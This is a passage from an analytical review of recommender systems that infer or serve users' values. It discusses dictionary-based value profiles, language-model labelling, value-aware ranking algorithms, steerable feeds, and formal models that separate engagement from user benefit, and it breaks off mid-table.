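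Chen and Ye translated the dictionary into Chinese, expanded it, and tested it on 230 people, finding correlations from −0.11 to 0.19. Counting words alone gives "I don't think integrity is important" a point for conformity, so their program reverses the count in any sentence with an odd number of negations. This fix is sensible but may not help much. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjusted their essay scores for negation and emphasis, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

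### The dictionary on book reviews

Nobody had tested the dictionary on book reviews, so Doting checked it before using it. Values are supposed to be stable, so a person's scores in one year should resemble their scores in another. In the original study, the scores of 1,235 bloggers correlated at 0.32 on average over about eight months. In the poetry reviews on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and discuss books, the average correlation was 0.08, and the highest for any value was 0.12.

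A broader set of Amazon book reviews gave similarly poor results, so poetry wasn't the cause. A shortage of text was more likely, since many users had written only one review in a given year and Doting takes 200 words as the minimum for a usable score. Stability rose with the required number of reviews, and on Goodreads it became comparable to the original study once users had at least four reviews a year. Ignoring words from book titles, so that praise for *The Power of Now* wouldn't count towards power, made almost no difference.

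Doting also drew a map of the four wider value groups, placing groups close together if their scores tended to rise and fall together. On the Goodreads map, self-transcendence was opposite openness to change, and self-enhancement was opposite conservation, so both pairs differed from those in Schwartz's circle. The original study's maps also had flaws, but both expected oppositions appeared in every collection of text. Doting drew the Goodreads map before applying the four-review rule, so the shortage of text may have distorted it too.

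Doting concluded that the dictionary can be applied to book reviews, because stability had improved and the four groups were at least distinct. That seems generous, since a reader who reviews war novels every year will write about danger and power every year, and will get a stable profile that describes the novels. Goodreads has no questionnaire answers to compare with, so the check can't distinguish a stable value from a stable taste in subject matter. In a study of whether recommended books match a reader's values, a list with more war novels would then seem to match those values when it only matches what the person reads.

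### Labelling posts with a language model

The items need value profiles too, and researchers increasingly get them from language models, which can take a whole sentence into account. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the text and images of each post, definitions of the 19 values and two worked examples. The model scored each value from 0 (the post didn't support it) to 6 (the post expressed it strongly). On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, the model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater's scores differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model did at least as well as the typical human on every value except stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

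These errors look small partly because most posts express few values. For example, a labeller that gave every post a zero for personal security would rarely be far wrong. The comparison also treats the average rating as the right answer, which assumes that each post has a single correct rating.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, questioned that assumption. They had 1,079 Americans rate 30 posts each, from a pool of 5,211, after training the raters and excluding those who failed a test. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Its raters all agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and didn't express tradition, but they were split on humility, with only some seeing a reminder to be humble about judging others.

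This kind of disagreement was common. Epstein and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation between two raters' orderings of the 19 values for a post. The correlation is interpreted much like Kendall's tau-b.

| An individual's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
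| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The low correlations make the disagreement look larger than it is. When two people each see one faintly expressed value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though 17 of their 19 scores are identical. When both see no values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out of the average. The order of the rows is more informative than the correlations themselves.

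On this measure, untrained GPT-4o did worse than a random other person, while in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues it beat the typical human. The posts came from the same collection, but the two tests measured different things. A model whose ratings are close to the average can have a small error and still fail to reproduce any one person's ordering. The prompts also differed, since only Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included worked examples. Newer models may well label posts more accurately than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but no single set of labels can agree with two readers who see different values in the same post.

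Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly readers held a value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Readers disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security, dominance and wealth. The disagreement about caring makes it harder to build a kinder feed.

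To adjust the model to an individual, Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 extra questions about posts that had divided an earlier group. The answers raised agreement from 0.294 to 0.334. This improvement is modest, and a platform would have to ask every user 25 questions to get it.

Language models can also infer the user's own profile. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a companion bot for a month, then used a model to predict their answers to the 57-item questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately with the real answers, but they overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants complained that the model gave too much weight to whatever they happened to mention. Tradition may be easy to miss in casual chat, since people seldom bring up a religious upbringing when talking about work. With 20 participants, these results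 are an early indication at best.

### Why noise limits any later gain

Suppose that each score is the sum of a person's real value and a random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences. If values don't change between two years and the errors are independent, the year-to-year correlation is an estimate of reliability. Errors weaken the link between the profile and anything it might predict:

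observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

If readers' actual universalism correlated at 0.30 with how much they enjoy nature writing, it would explain 9% of the variation in enjoyment. A profile with a reliability of 0.32, as in the blogs, would correlate with enjoyment at 0.17 and explain 3%. A profile with a reliability of 0.08, as in the unfiltered poetry reviews, would correlate at 0.08 and explain under 1%. Errors in the books' own value labels would weaken the link further.

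If one year of writing has a reliability of 0.32, pooling k such years of text raises it to 0.32k/(1 + 0.32(k − 1)), which is 0.70 after five years. But pooling reduces only random error, so the war-novel reader's profile would be just as misleading after five years as after one.

The effect of noise in a user's value profile depends on how the recommender uses the profile. A model that learns to predict clicks will learn to give a noisy profile little weight, so its accuracy should barely change. A system that reorders a list to fit the profile doesn't discount the noise in this way. It gives up accuracy to match the profile's errors as well as the user's real values, and matching the errors doesn't benefit the user.

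Measured alignment may still rise with a noisy profile if researchers use the same profile to build the list and to score it, because the list then gets credit for matching the profile's errors. Doting uses one dictionary profile for both purposes and treats it as the ground truth about the reader's values. Scoring the lists against questionnaire answers instead would show how much of a gain was real, but the Goodreads data don't allow this.

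### The privacy cost of not asking

Inference can cover many more people than a survey. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had survey answers from 1,521 Facebook users but status updates from 141,408. People can skip a questionnaire, and they know what they are disclosing if they answer it. But if a platform infers their values from their reviews, they may never learn that the profile exists, let alone that it contains a mistake.

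A value profile can also reveal more than its purpose requires. When Ponizovskiy and colleagues applied the dictionary to American political texts, Republican-leaning blogs and Republican manifestos contained more tradition words than their Democratic counterparts. A profile that a bookshop built to recommend novels could therefore give some indication of how a customer votes. The weak correlations make such guesses unreliable, which gives individuals some protection, but a wrong guess can also do harm if someone acts on it, and better language models will make the guesses more accurate.

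Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system models a person's values well and uses them against the person's interests. A recommender that has learned that a user values security could use the same profile to show them reassuring, accurate safety advice or alarming posts that keep them scrolling.

One compromise is for the system to infer a draft profile and let the user inspect, correct or delete it. This would restore some consent and remove some errors. But it relies on users noticing what is wrong, and they may be too easily impressed. Thirteen of the 20 participants in the chatbot study finished convinced that AI can understand human values, even though the AI's predictions matched their own answers only moderately well.

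## Ways of building values into a ranking algorithm

A recommender can use a value profile as an input or as a target. When the profile is an input, engineers still train the system to predict what the person will choose, and the profile is additional data for that prediction. When it is a target, they design the ranking to fit the profile, even if that means showing items the person is less likely to choose.

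The two uses can conflict. Suppose people who value security tend to tap on alarming crime stories. A news app that takes the profile as an input will learn this pattern, predict those readers' taps better and show them more of these stories. An app that takes the profile as a target might show them practical safety advice instead, and lose some taps.

### Values as an input

Doting added value profiles to four common algorithms, each in a different way. The simplest, UserKNN, is a form of collaborative filtering that finds the k people most similar to a reader and recommends what they liked. Similarity normally depends only on ratings. Doting's version mixes in the similarity of two users' value profiles:

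Sim(u, v) = α · Sim_rating(u, v) + (1 − α) · Sim_values(u, v).

Suppose Ana's rating similarity is 0.6 with Ben and 0.2 with Cara, while her value similarity is −0.2 with Ben and 0.9 with Cara. If α is 0.8, Ben scores 0.44 and Cara 0.34, so Ben is the closer neighbour. If α is 0.5, Ben scores 0.20 and Cara 0.55, and Cara's books count for more.

This algorithm does not adjust α, so if the word counts give a wrong estimate of Cara's values, that estimate gets the same weight as a correct one. A developer can try several settings of α and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions, but Doting's search for good settings covered the number of neighbours but not α.

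The two similarities may also be on different scales in practice. Doting uses cosines for both so that they can be combined meaningfully, but the readers in the Goodreads data wrote only about 78 reviews each, from a very large catalogue. If two readers with 78 reviews each share four books and give every book the same rating, their rating similarity is 4/78, or 0.05, while their value similarity could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Values could therefore dominate the choice of neighbours even when α is fairly high.

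Matrix factorisation, the method that gives each user and each item a short list of learned numbers, offers a more flexible way in. Doting's version computes

score = q · (p + Wv),

where q is the book's list, p is the reader's list and v holds the reader's ten value scores. W is a table of learned numbers that converts the ten scores into a list of the same length as p. If q is (1, 0.5) and p is (0.3, 0.2), the score without values is 0.4. If W turns the reader's profile into (0.2, −0.1), the sum in brackets becomes (0.5, 0.1) and the score rises to 0.55.

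Training takes pairs of books, one the reader chose and one they didn't, and adjusts p, q and W until the chosen book scores higher. If the profile doesn't help, training can shrink W towards zero, so a bad signal does less harm than with a fixed α. The possible benefit is also limited for a reader with a long history, because training could reach the same sum by adjusting p alone. W should matter most for newcomers, because all readers share it and it turns a newcomer's profile into a first guess at their tastes. But a newcomer who hasn't written any reviews has no word-count profile, so the guess would have to start from a questionnaire.

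DeepFM, the third algorithm, takes a list of features, such as the reader's identity and the book's identity, and Doting adds the ten value scores to the list. One part of the model learns how pairs of features work together:

Σ (eᵢ · eⱼ) xᵢ xⱼ,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and eᵢ is a list of numbers that the model learns for it. One term in the sum combines the reader's tradition score with a particular book, so the model can learn that the book appeals to people who value tradition. (A term that combines two facts about the reader can't affect the ranking, since it adds the same amount to every book.) The other part is a neural network that can learn more complicated combinations.

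This flexibility requires a lot of data, and 99.7% of possible reader-book pairs in Doting's dataset have no review. Doting also questions whether a value profile belongs in this kind of model, because the model's extra features usually describe a situation, such as the time of day, whereas a person's values are meant to hold across situations.

The last algorithm, SASRec, predicts a reader's next book from the order of their previous ones. It works out which earlier books matter most and condenses the history into a list of numbers, h. Doting joins the value profile to h at the final layer, just before the model scores the books. In its simplest form, this amounts to

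score = q · (Ah + Bv),

where A and B are learned tables. Joining the two so late keeps the profile from interfering with how the model reads the sequence. However, it also means that the profile can't help the model decide which earlier books matter. And Bv is the same whatever the reader has just finished, so someone halfway through a trilogy gets the same push from their values as someone looking for something new.

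None of these four designs optimises for values, although Doting presents them as evidence that values can be an optimisation target. UserKNN has no training objective, the other three train only to predict choices, and Doting measured alignment afterwards. Any gain in alignment is therefore a side effect of using the profile to make predictions, and the crime-story example shows that using the profile could also reduce alignment.

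An input can also be text. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a live experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions of users' interests, and another model used them to find candidate items. The descriptions brought back old interests that the existing system had neglected in favour of recent behaviour. They were still an input, because users hadn't asked for anything and the system inferred the descriptions to find things people would like.

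### Values as a target

Designers can build values into a ranking algorithm at several points. According to Stray and colleagues, they can add an objective during training, favor new versions that improve a chosen measure when deciding what to launch, or change the list of items when it is served. Changing the list requires the least access to the system. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did it without X's help, by fetching posts from people's feeds through a browser extension and reordering them.

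To score a post, they multiply each of its value labels (0 to 6) by the user's weight for that value (−1 to 1) and add up the results:

S = Σ wᵢ lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the label for value i and wᵢ is the user's weight. The system sorts posts by score, and tied posts stay in the platform's order.

In this invented example, a user weights independent thoughts at 1, caring at 0.5, power at −0.5 and all other values at 0.

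| Post, in the platform's order | Independent thoughts | Caring | Power | Score | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Football result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Explainer on black holes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Food bank volunteers | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Billionaire's gift to a hospital | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The billionaire's gift strongly expresses two values, caring and power, but they cancel out, so it gets the same score as a football result that expresses neither. The user might find the gift inspiring or loathe it as self-promotion, and a weighted sum can't easily represent either reaction. Suppose the user likes posts about caring, is indifferent to posts about power and dislikes posts that combine them. The weight on caring must then be positive and the weight on power zero, which gives the combination a positive score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues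 acknowledge that linear weights miss such preferences. An extra weight for each pair of values would help, but 19 values make 171 pairs, far too many for sliders.

The labels also lose information, because a post that contradicts a value gets a 0, the same as a post that has nothing to do with it. A cruel joke about food bank volunteers would get the same 0 for caring as the football result.

To make values a target during training, a designer can add a penalty for a poor match with the user's values to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

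L = L_choices + λ L_values.

Training adjusts the model's settings to minimize L, and λ determines how much accuracy the designer will give up for a better match. Training can shrink W but not λ, so the model learns to match the profile even if the profile is wrong.

Finding a suitable penalty is also difficult. Doting suggests Kendall's tau-b as a possible target, but tau-b changes only when two values swap places or become tied. The usual training methods make many tiny adjustments and follow the improvement. Most of these adjustments would leave tau-b unchanged, so a designer would need a smoother approximation. Changing λ also normally requires retraining the model, unless the balance between the goals is itself an input, as in Wilm and Normann's shopping model.

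A weighted sum lets a system trade one goal for another, which doesn't suit every request. If someone never wants to see war films, a war film with high enough predicted engagement could still make the list. A minimum requirement prevents this by dropping every item whose alignment score is below a threshold and ranking the rest as usual. However, a small labelling error can then decide whether an item keeps its full rank or disappears, and a strict threshold may leave too few items to fill the screen. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2025) mentions multiplying the two scores as another possibility, which would put items that do very badly on either goal near the bottom of the list without removing them.

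### What re-ranking can't reach

Re-ranking can only reorder the items that earlier stages have chosen. If X gathers no posts about science for a feed, giving science more weight won't bring any to the top. In one experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reordered about 270 posts from each person's feed by one of the values that the person held most strongly, but they had to skip any value that none of the posts expressed. The posts had also passed through X's engagement ranking, so even the value-based feeds consisted of posts that X predicted people would engage with.

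Doting cites this limit as a reason to prefer early integration, where values influence what the system chooses from the full catalogue. Its designs still don't make values a target, so a book that suits the reader's values makes the list only if the model also expects the reader to choose it. Re-ranking serves values directly but has fewer items to work with. To serve values directly across the full catalogue, a system would have to judge every item against each person's wishes, and using a language model for that would cost far too much.

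### Steering a feed in plain words

Several recent systems let people describe what they want in a sentence. Most of these descriptions are stated preferences, though some express a value. A sentence can also capture combinations that sliders miss, such as posts that are "funny and witty but not mean", an example from *CTRL-Rec*.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system that Meta has tested on live traffic. Users can type or speak a request, choose topics on a settings page, or tap one of several buttons that a language model writes to fit a particular post. Suppose a user types "more science, less celebrity gossip". The system handles the request in five steps:

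1. A language model updates a written profile of the user's likes and dislikes. It merges repeated requests and removes old entries that conflict with new ones.
2. Because science is a new interest, the system searches Meta's posts for it, ranks the results with a fast model and stores the best ones.
3. When the feed next loads, the system adds some of the stored posts to the usual candidates.
4. A smaller language model compares all the candidates with the profile. It gives a positive alignment score to posts that match a like and a negative one to posts that match a dislike.
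5. The system drops posts below a threshold and ranks the others by a weighted sum, score = λ · alignment + (1 − λ) · engagement.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and the threshold is −0.5. A gossip post has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and an alignment of −0.9, so the system drops it. A football post with an engagement of 0.6 and an alignment of 0 scores 0.36. A stored science post with an engagement of 0.3 and an alignment of 0.9 scores 0.54, so it ranks first. Ranking by engagement alone would have put the gossip post first and the science post last, if the system had found the science post at all.

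Xu and colleagues trained a separate model to score how well a post matched a user's profile, first on labels from larger language models and then on what users did, such as dismissing a post. Meta's existing ranker could not provide this score, because its predictions of whether someone would tap "Show less" were almost the same for posts that matched the user's profile and posts that didn't.

This model's reported accuracy of 98.85% is less impressive than it sounds, because the other reported figures imply that only about 3% of the test posts matched the user's profile. A model that called every post a mismatch would have been right about 97% of the time. The model is still useful. On a separate set of 1,029 examples labelled by people, it found 75% of the matching posts, and 76% of the posts it called matches were correct.

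The live test ran for several months in the United States and Canada. People with the full system dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer than people with the ordinary feed. Adding the new buttons without changing the ranking produced no significant fall in either, so the benefit came from acting on the feedback, not just from collecting it. The effects are small, perhaps because most people rarely use such controls, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The test included only the buttons, to keep differences between interfaces from affecting the results, so it is good evidence for acting on explicit feedback but not for typed or spoken requests.

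Meta's system searches for extra candidates whenever someone expresses a new interest. *CTRL-Rec* has a more thorough solution, which is to score the entire catalogue against each request. It adds a term to the ordinary score:

score = base score + w · v(u, i, r),

where v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given the request r. To avoid asking a language model about every item, Carroll and colleagues first had one judge 220,000 simulated cases involving films. They then trained two smaller models to reproduce its judgments:

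v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i).

One model turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each film. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so a new request requires only one new list and some multiplication. This takes little enough computation to use when selecting candidates, so the request can affect which films are chosen from the full catalogue.

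Carroll and colleagues found that adding the two scores worked badly, probably because the scores were distributed so differently. They got better results by ranking the films separately on each score and combining the ranks. Combining ranks might also improve Doting's mixture of rating similarity and value similarity.

In one study, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system and another with only genre and decade filters. They rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7 with written requests and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, so there was no sign that steering reduced engagement. But 19 film enthusiasts are too few to rule out a modest loss.

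### When the request is misread or incomplete

Some rankers handle requests for less of something badly. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing written profiles of film viewers changed the recommendations as requested. One ranker recommended the films whose descriptions were most similar to the profile. It measured similarity with a standard text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. When a profile was edited to request less of a topic, films about that topic moved up, because any mention of war, even a request to avoid it, makes a profile more similar to the description of a war film. *CTRL-Rec* also compares lists of numbers, but it trains them on whether a film satisfies the request, which should reduce the problem.

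Another ranker, which used a language model to score each film, moved films in the right direction, but not far. Zhou and colleagues measured the chance that a film with the unwanted feature would rank above one without it. A request to avoid a genre lowered this chance by 6.5 percentage points on average. For more specific content that viewers might find upsetting, the average fall was 1.7 points, and for films in which the dog dies it was only 0.1.

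Much of the trouble was that the model lacked information about the films. When Zhou and colleagues added a note to each description saying whether the film contained the upsetting content, the fall grew from 1.7 points to 17. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models have far more information about films. But the description of a new or obscure item may still leave out what a user wants to avoid.

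Zhou and colleagues also checked whether steering damaged accuracy. They took the film that each person had actually watched next and ranked it among 50 films that were alike on the steered topic. On average, steering moved it by less than four places. This is only mildly reassuring, because there wasn't much accuracy to lose. Before steering, the film's average place was about 20th, and random guessing would have put it at about 25th.

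A system can also follow a request exactly and still disappoint, because people leave out things that matter to them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of post they would find useful or annoying. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and the rest had no preference. Other participants revised their descriptions alone with similar written guidance, and were almost evenly split between their old and new feeds. The interviewer's questions seem to have helped people notice choices they hadn't thought about.

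Some preferences are hard to put into words, even with help. Some participants in *Bonsai* (2025), which also built feeds from written descriptions, struggled to do so and wanted to show the system examples of posts they liked or disliked. The system would then have to infer what the examples had in common, much as an ordinary recommender does with clicks, but the user would have chosen the examples deliberately.

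## When accuracy has to fall and when it need not

A recommender system need not lose accuracy if it uses a value profile only as an input, because its model can learn to ignore the profile. If the system instead tries to match its recommendations to the profile, it will sometimes pass over the item a person is most likely to choose, so it must lose some accuracy once its predictions are good enough. Both claims assume that accuracy means predicting clicks, ratings or purchases. If researchers instead measure whether people were glad of what they saw, recommendations that are less accurate in that sense can count as an improvement.

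### Extra information and the weight it gets

A rule that predicts a reader's choices from their history and value profile can give the profile no weight, so the best such rule is at least as accurate as the best rule that uses history alone. If accuracy falls when researchers add a profile, the likely causes are noise in the profile, too little data, poor tuning, or a profile weight fixed in advance.

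Suppose a bookshop has two estimates of how much a reader likes nature writing, one from the reader's ratings and one from their value profile. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The rating estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of 4, and the value estimate has one of 36. If the shop gives them weights of w and 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

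4w² + 36(1 − w)².

Equal weights give 10, which is far worse than using the ratings alone. Weights of 0.9 on ratings and 0.1 on values give 3.6, the lowest possible. Any positive weight on values below 0.2 is better than ignoring them, while any weight above 0.2 is worse than ignoring them.

The profile removes at most a tenth of the error here, because the ratings are already fairly good. It would help more with a new user. If the rating estimate also had an error variance of 36, weighting the two estimates equally would halve that variance to 18.

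The gain also depends on the two errors being independent. That is doubtful when the profile is drawn from book reviews, because a war-novel reader's ratings and reviews may both exaggerate the same taste. In the bookshop example, if the errors have a correlation of one third, the best weight on the value estimate is zero.

A model that learns its own weights avoids the worst mistakes, but it needs enough data to learn them. In ordinary linear regression, ten useless inputs raise the expected squared error on new cases by roughly 10% with 100 training examples, and by 0.1% with 10,000. This protection also applies only to the measure the model is trained on, and only if people behave in the test as they did in training. A drop in accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the model before concluding that values and accuracy conflict. But even a better model may gain nothing from using values,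 since their best weight may be zero.

### What a different ranking goal costs

If a system knows every item's exact chance of a click, sorting by that chance gives the highest expected accuracy. Suppose the top two stories have chances of 0.30 and 0.20. A hit in second place adds 0.37 points less to the DCG than a hit in first, so swapping the stories lowers the expected DCG by 0.10 × 0.37, or 0.037 points. Any swap that puts a less likely item above a more likely one lowers the expected DCG in the same way, whatever the reason for the swap.

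Giving values a small weight in the ranking reduces accuracy very little, because it reorders only items that users are almost equally likely to choose. Doubling that small weight roughly doubles both the number of swaps and the average accuracy lost per swap, so the total loss roughly quadruples while the gain in alignment only doubles. Each further gain in alignment of the same size therefore reduces accuracy more than the last.

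Because real predictions contain errors, giving some weight to users' values can raise accuracy. Suppose a news app's model underestimates the chance of a click by four percentage points whenever a story fits the reader's values. It correctly gives a gossip story a 30% chance, but it gives a science story that fits the reader's values 28% when the true figure is 32%. Adding a bonus of 0.04 to stories that fit the reader's values puts the science story first and improves accuracy. A bonus of 0.15 is too large, because it would also rank a science story with a true chance of 24% above the gossip story.

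As the weight on values increases, accuracy may rise for a while before it falls. A better ranker has fewer errors for the value score to correct, so there is less room for accuracy to rise. An accuracy gain from adding values to a weak ranker may therefore disappear with a strong one.

Predictions of what people value also contain errors. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analysed rankers that add up weighted predictions of several behaviours, such as clicks, likes and shares. In their model, users benefit when the weights favour behaviours that reflect what users value and that the platform can predict accurately. They designed weights for Facebook using data on about 70 million shared URLs. Weights that accounted for prediction error delivered more value to users than weights that didn't, and also reduced misinformation, which the model had not targeted.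 A signal that reflects people's values well but is hard to predict should therefore get less weight than its importance alone would suggest.

### Clicks and later approval

Suppose item A has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.05 chance that the person will later approve of having seen it. Item B has a 0.20 chance of a click and a 0.15 chance of later approval. Showing B instead of A loses a third of the clicks and triples approval. This would count as a loss of accuracy in an evaluation based on clicks and a gain in one based on approval, and both evaluations would be correct.

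A platform that cares about both clicks and approval can score each item as clicks plus w times approval. The two items tie at w = 1, so B ranks first if the platform considers an approval worth more than a click. Click data cannot determine how much an approval is worth relative to a click.

Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results could make any failure look like a success. The remedy is to choose the measure before running the test and to report clicks as well. Approval can also be the wrong measure. Stray and colleagues (2022) discuss a person with an eating disorder who says they want to see dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos harm people with the disorder, it is unclear whether a platform should grant the request, and the person's approval afterwards wouldn't make the videos harmless.

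The choice of measure matters only if clicks and approval come apart. Several formal models describe when they do.

### How a longer visit can be worth less

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each item is worth v on average to the user's reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. As before, q is the chance that the reflective self still wants more after an item, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The expected net benefit of a visit is

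(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term is the benefit from the items the reflective self wanted. The second is the time lost after it had had enough. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, raising p has these effects:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

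A platform that observes only the length of visits will keep raising p until visits reach ten items, at which point the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement always leads to zero benefit for the user when content differs only in p. On such content, a platform that predicts engagement more accurately will reach zero benefit more reliably.

Content usually differs in other ways too, and more compelling items may also be better. If v rises with p, some increase in p can benefit the user, so removing everything compelling would be a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, there are only two reasons. Either the engaging content hooks people more, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a shorter series would do.

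They also show when engagement is a good guide. Suppose no content has a p above 0.05, the average value of an item is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content leads to visits of about five items. Maximising engagement then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 0.6, out of about 5. A platform could use a fairly small survey to find out whether its content is like this. If people are less satisfied after long visits than after moderate ones, the content is probably too compelling.

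The model simplifies by treating items as independent draws from a fixed pool and users as unchanging, so nobody forms a habit. It also assumes that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it and will stay away if not. Someone who misjudges this could keep making visits that aren't worth it, and the platform would never get the warning that a sudden departure provides.

### Using return visits to detect considered choices

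Behaviour within a visit mixes impulse with considered choice. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two by looking at when people come back. They assume that a visit can raise the chance of another in two ways. Impulsive satisfaction produces a strong pull that fades quickly, and real benefit produces a pull that lasts. The rate of return at time t is

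λ(t) = μ + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)),

where μ is the person's ordinary rate of visiting, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the impulsive and the lasting pull, and they depend on how well the items in that visit matched the person's impulsive and considered tastes. The numbers b₁ and b₂ set how fast each pull fades. With the values that Agarwal and colleagues use in their simulations, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, only 2% of the impulsive pull remains after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the lasting one.

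With enough data, the timing of visits is provably sufficient to recover both sets of tastes, provided that the two pulls fade at different rates and the visits cover a wide enough range of content. In simulations, ranking by the recovered considered tastes gave users the highest benefit possible. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes, a stand-in for ranking by engagement, gave roughly half that benefit when the tastes conflicted even slightly.

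This result comes from simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the study did not test the method on real users. The method may also need far more data than one person can supply. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits by a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app 100 times a day about 28 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but this would blur the individual differences that a recommender needs.

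The proof also assumes that what people see does not depend on when they visited before, and a recommender that keeps learning from each visit would probably violate this assumption. Compulsive content that keeps someone coming back for years is another problem, because its pull fades slowly and looks just like benefit. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model and warn that a platform could raise its count of daily users by making visits more compulsive. Return visits are probably a better sign of benefit than clicks, but they could become unreliable if a platform tried to maximise them.

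### Why serving values still requires predicting choices

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains that if clicks mislead, recommending whatever would benefit people most can still fail, because they may not watch it. One of the three once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, and returned it unwatched four months later.

In their model, every option has some enrichment (the benefit a person would get from it) and some temptation (its immediate appeal). The person picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and can always choose an outside option, such as another app or sleep. In this invented example, the person weights enrichment at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75.

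| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 5 | 4.00 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the person leaves to scroll instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the science show, they watch it and get 6. If it recommends both the science show and the cat video, they watch the cat video and get 2, so an extra recommendation can leave them worse off.

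Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the person goes elsewhere. To do this, the platform has to predict what the person will choose, so accuracy helps it serve people's values even though accuracy is a poor goal in itself. The best strategy may also lead people to leave the platform. For example, a student who should be revising for an exam is best served by recommendations that aren't tempting enough to keep them from revising.

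The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. When Anwar and colleagues simulated a platform that had to estimate this information from past choices and ratings, its strategy still beat rankings by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. They also tested the strategy on MovieLens film ratings. Because the data don't record which films people were offered and turned down, they simulated the choices with their own model, so the test can't show whether real viewers choose as the model assumes. The researchers expect the results to apply more to services such as Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to social feeds, where people see almost everything they scroll past.

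People can also try to train the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose a reader spends an average of ten minutes on each gossip story they open and four on each science story, and opens every science story. An algorithm that maximises time spent will switch to science only if the reader opens fewer than 40% of the gossip stories it shows. By skipping gossip, the reader gives up some enjoyment now to get a better feed later.

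Shirali proves that this benefits only people who look far enough ahead. The others end up following the algorithm's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead people need to look. The result generously assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how different kinds of users behave and responds perfectly. It is still a reason to add controls for refusing content, because without them even a determined reader has to give up a lot of gossip before the algorithm learns what they want.

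### When accuracy and diversity stop conflicting

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that much of the conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from measures that count every good item on a list, when people can use only a few of them. Researchers have long treated diversity as something a recommender must give up accuracy to achieve.

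They borrow an example from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. A viewer wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on the other 30%. In the model, a film of the wrong genre is worth nothing that evening. A film of the right genre has a random value, which the system can't predict, from a distribution in which very good films are rare. With an average value of 1 for films of the right genre, two possible lists of ten films compare as follows:

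| List | Expected value of all ten films together | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
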